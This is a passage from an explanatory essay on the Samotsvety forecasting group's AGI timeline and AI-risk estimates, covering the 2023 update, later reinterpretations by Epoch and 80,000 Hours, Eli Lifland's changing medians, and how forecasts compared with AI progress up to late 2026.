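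Lifland was less wrong about Ukraine, but he too had thought an invasion less likely than not. A commenter objected that it is easy to find bad calls by any group after the fact, and that a proper comparison would fix the questions beforehand. Lifland agreed and said he would like to see such a tournament. The superforecaster who had raised independent elicitation thought his colleagues sometimes didn't try as hard as they could, because they had no incentive to study every question in depth. He placed them between Metaculus and an ideal group, and thought Samotsvety was close to the ideal. But he also noted that Samotsvety was less diverse than the larger platforms and combined forecasts in a simpler way. The XPT's numbers came from 88 superforecasters, compared with Samotsvety's eleven members, so any one person's quirks affected them less.

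Lifland ranked AI specialists who had great judgement but hadn't spent long forecasting the risk fourth, although he could imagine them as high as second. He put surveys of AI researchers in general in the last category, along with Metaculus. He thought the respondents gave incoherent answers, with very different dates for human-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labour. He would have needed a survey average of about 25% from fairly coherent experts, or about 10% from still incoherent ones, to lower his own probability of AGI by 2100 from 80% to 70%.

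Yagudin was surprised that only 17% of respondents to a survey of natural language processing researchers had agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in their field. The result moved him somewhat towards later AGI and lower risk. He gave this kind of evidence noticeably more weight than another of Samotsvety's founders did.

The two halves of Samotsvety disagreed mainly about how dangerous AGI would be, but the XPT superforecasters also doubted that it would arrive. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, under almost the same definition that the FTX Foundation had used. Samotsvety's most sceptical member had given 10% by 2042, a deadline 28 years earlier. The superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2100 can't be lower than 13%, so their 2.13% for catastrophe implies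 a risk of at most about 16% if AGI arrives. That is roughly half of Samotsvety's 31% for takeover given TAI.

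## How have the members' numbers changed since 2022?

Samotsvety soon moved even further from the superforecasters on timing. In January 2023, four months after the survey, members met to discuss the arrival of AGI again because the research group Epoch AI wanted a newer estimate for a review of AI forecasts. This time, *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) included the individual answers of eight forecasters, identified by number rather than name.

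The question was when an AI system would first be able to pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try hard to unmask the AI and the human participants try hard to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants, who must be in the top 5% for knowledge and can consult experts.

The organisers knew the definition was imperfect, because judges might still be able to tell that an AI was not human long after it had become very capable and valuable. So they told forecasters to follow the definition "in spirit".

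### The eight answers

The last three columns give the year by which each person thought the chance of AGI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | N/A |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
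| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | N/A |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The numbering skips F2, and the group didn't explain why.

The mean 50% year is 2041, later than six of the eight answers, because F8 and F9 answered 2050 and 2060. The median is 2038.

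The forecasters who expected AGI early were not always the most confident that it would arrive by 2100. F1 gave the second-highest probability for 2030 but the third-lowest for 2100, with an increase of only three percentage points between 2050 and 2100. F4's probability was below average for 2030 but the highest for 2100.

F1 and F6 have no 90% year because they gave AGI only an 80% to 90% chance of *ever* arriving. Both thought some other catastrophe might prevent it. F6 added that such risks would grow as more advanced AI came into use, for example in nuclear command and control. These answers make it more plausible that fear of other disasters explained the 2022 gap between one member's 99.5% for transformative AI and at most 80% for AGI.

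The mean of 2164 leaves these two out. Treating their 90% year as "never" and taking the median of all eight gives 2225.

Samotsvety also published "confidence intervals", which measure how much the forecasters disagreed with each other, not how unsure they were about AGI. The 80% interval for the 50% year runs from 2030 to 2053, but this doesn't mean the group gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving between those dates. Its average 10% and 90% years were much further apart, at 2026 and 2164.

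The group calculated a 95% interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how far answers typically fall from their mean.) For the 90% year, the standard deviation is about 80 years, so the interval is 2164 plus or minus 156 years. It starts in 2008, although nobody had answered earlier than 2075. The formula suits answers that cluster evenly around their mean, which these six answers did not do.

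### Why the estimates rose

Samotsvety described its 2022 probabilities of AGI, 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100, as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for 2100 but understates the change for 2042, since drawing straight lines between each forecaster's new answers gives an average of about 53% by late 2042. The group now gave AGI by 2030 about the same probability it had given AGI by 2042 four months earlier.

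Samotsvety (2023) gave three reasons. First, members had had more time to think, including about selection effects in the arguments they came across, the subject of Sempere's essay that month. Second, they had spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems and had watched other people build new applications on them. Third, Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

The remaining reason was a change of method. Some members still gave substantial weight to general rules such as Laplace's law, but the group relied more on thinking through how AI might progress year by year. Laplace's law estimates the chance of a first success from a record of failures. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts is k / (n + k + 1). If each year from 1956, the usual starting date for AI as a field, to 2022 counts as a failed attempt, the chance of success by the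 end of 2030 is 8/76, or about 11%. A forecaster who stops relying on a rule like this can reach a much higher estimate without learning anything new about AI.

Members thought the chance of AGI by 2030 depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, and that AGI by then was roughly 20% more likely if China did neither.

### Did the forecasters converge?

The new answers look much closer together than those from 2022. They ranged from 20% to 40% for 2030 and from 44% to 75% for 2050, while the 2022 answers for AGI within 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%. Because the dates differ, the table below uses the straight-line estimates for late 2042. As before, the ratios compare the odds at the two extremes.

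| Deadline | 2022, eleven members | Ratio of odds | January 2023, eight forecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2042 | 10–70% | 21 | about 36–64% | about 3 |
| 2100 | 45–80% | about 5 | 67–93% | about 6.5 |

Disagreement about the next two decades shrank a lot. For 2100 the range narrowed in percentage points, but in odds it grew slightly.

Some of the narrowing may come from a change in who took part. Samotsvety thanked ten people for joining the discussion, submitting forecasts or both. Three of the 2022 forecasters, Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov, were not among them, while Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur were new. The group called the two sets of forecasters "very similar", but losing one person could have removed the 10% or the 70% answer. A random selection of eight of the original eleven would leave out at least one of those two answers about half the time.

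The definition had changed as well. In 2022 each member had to decide what would count as an economic transformation, whereas a test is more specific. The members had also just met to discuss the question, which could have brought their answers closer together, whether through good arguments or herding.

It's also unclear which way the new definition should have moved the dates. A commenter, aogara, pointed out that an AI might transform the economy while judges could still tell it was an AI, or pass the test but change little because of regulation or cost. Yagudin replied that the instruction to follow the definition "in spirit" was meant to deal with such cases. aogara accepted this but still thought that "AGI" lumped together systems with very different risks.

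Samotsvety did not ask about risk again, so there is no second set of answers to compare with the 3% and 91.5% for AI takeover.

### How other people used the figures

David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch's review, processed the eight forecasts differently. He fitted a gamma distribution, a curve often used for waiting times, to each person's answers, which gave him a probability for every year. He then combined the eight curves using the geometric mean of odds.

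| | Samotsvety's means | Atkinson's refit |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 31% | 28% |
| AGI by 2050 | 63% | 59% |
| AGI by 2100 | 81% | 89% |
| 10% year | 2026 | 2024 |
| 50% year | 2041 | 2043 |
| 90% year | 2164 | 2104 |

Atkinson called the results "pretty similar", which is true up to 2050. But his 89% for 2100 is higher than six of the eight forecasters' answers, and the year by which he gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving is earlier than any of theirs. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view of F1 and F6 that AGI may never arrive.

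Epoch AI used the refit in its review, with 60% for 2050. Its staff rated how much they trusted each forecast. Among the five based on judgement, they gave Samotsvety's the most weight, 0.40, compared with 0.23 for Metaculus. The weighted average of the five had a median of 2045, though Epoch warned readers not to take the weights too literally. The two groups also knew each other. Samotsvety called Epoch's staff "colleagues", and Epoch thanked Yagudin for his comments on the review.

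80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* then brought the refit to a wider audience, giving Samotsvety's forecast as about 28% by 2030. Its summary table wrongly lists Samotsvety's definition as "Same definition as above", meaning a four-part Metaculus definition that includes robotic manipulation. Samotsvety's forecasters had considered a Turing test with no robotics. The article criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict because robotics is lagging behind, but that criticism doesn't apply to Samotsvety's numbers.

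### Lifland's changing median

Samotsvety seems not to have published another group forecast on AGI or AI risk since. Lifland has the fullest record of later forecasts of any member, because forecasting AI became his job. He works at the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans at almost everything during 2027. Sempere and the others seem to have no comparable record.

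The dates below are Lifland's medians, the years by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. In the later entries, AGI means "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives most of the figures. The last comes from subtracting the shift of about 1.5 years reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

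| Date of forecast | Median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He assumed that people drawn to AI were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model, and high scores on an AI research benchmark |
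| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Partly corrections to that model |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than he expected |

In 2021, Lifland's view was close to Sempere's argument about selection effects. Over about the next four years, he moved his median earlier by 29 years, partly because of evidence about AI and partly, by his own account, because of the people he spent time with.

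Lifland's figures also help show how quickly views changed around the January 2023 meeting. In September 2022 he put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 9%. Four months later, none of the eight forecasters put it below 20%. The group thanked Lifland, among others, so he may have been one of the eight. If he was, his estimate had roughly doubled or more.

Lifland changed his mind less than his move from 2031 back to 2035 suggests. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview released in August but evidently recorded before the April revision, he said his *most likely* year had stayed around 2028 or 2029. His median was later because he also saw a substantial chance that AGI would take decades. If it doesn't arrive soon, he expects progress to slow in the 2030s, when companies can no longer expand their computing power and research staff so quickly.

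The same long tail appears in his August 2026 forecast for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives his 10% date as June 2027, his median as January 2030 and his 90% date as October 2070.

Less than three months later he changed his mind again. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

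All six authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, for which Lifland's median had been 2030. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If that range covers each author's own estimate, Lifland's is at least 35%, and his median must be well before the 2033 he gave in April.

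The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Its authors published quickly, warned of possible errors and couldn't settle on why their earlier model had been wrong. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which the AI Futures Project made explicit only in August. The latest dates therefore aren't directly comparable with forecasts from 2022, which allowed for wars and other interruptions.

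The November post gives no new probability for AI takeover or existential catastrophe, which Lifland earlier put at 35% and 50%. But it calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown, on the grounds that companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher. In 2022 Lifland put the risk at 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030. If he still holds that view, the fact that he now expects AGI sooner implies a higher overall risk than the 50% he gave then.

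### The timing forecasts in late 2026

It is unclear whether the best AI systems of late 2026 could pass Samotsvety's test. Scores on maths and coding benchmarks don't settle this, because judges can probe for any weakness. They might even recognise a system as an AI because it is too fast or knows too much.

The evidence about the pace of AI progress is better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

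Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected AI to have little effect on growth or employment by now.

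*AI 2027* does well in Todd's review, though the people who wrote it did much of the grading. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%. The scenario was too fast, but most other forecasts were too slow by a larger margin.

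The evidence so far favours Samotsvety over the XPT superforecasters it differed from in 2022, though neither forecast has been fully tested. According to 80,000 Hours, the superforecasters' median date for a 25% chance of AGI was in the late 2040s, while Samotsvety's 2023 figures imply about 2029.

Superforecasters have since raised their expectations, though not to Samotsvety's level. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. The experts' median year was 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform strong professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical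 occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The same panel again underestimated the near term. Superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But faster progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean earlier AGI, and someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to the abilities that matter can expect both high scores and late AGI. Epoch's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is still decades away. Epoch sees disagreement over how much benchmarks reveal as a crucial difference between him and Lifland.
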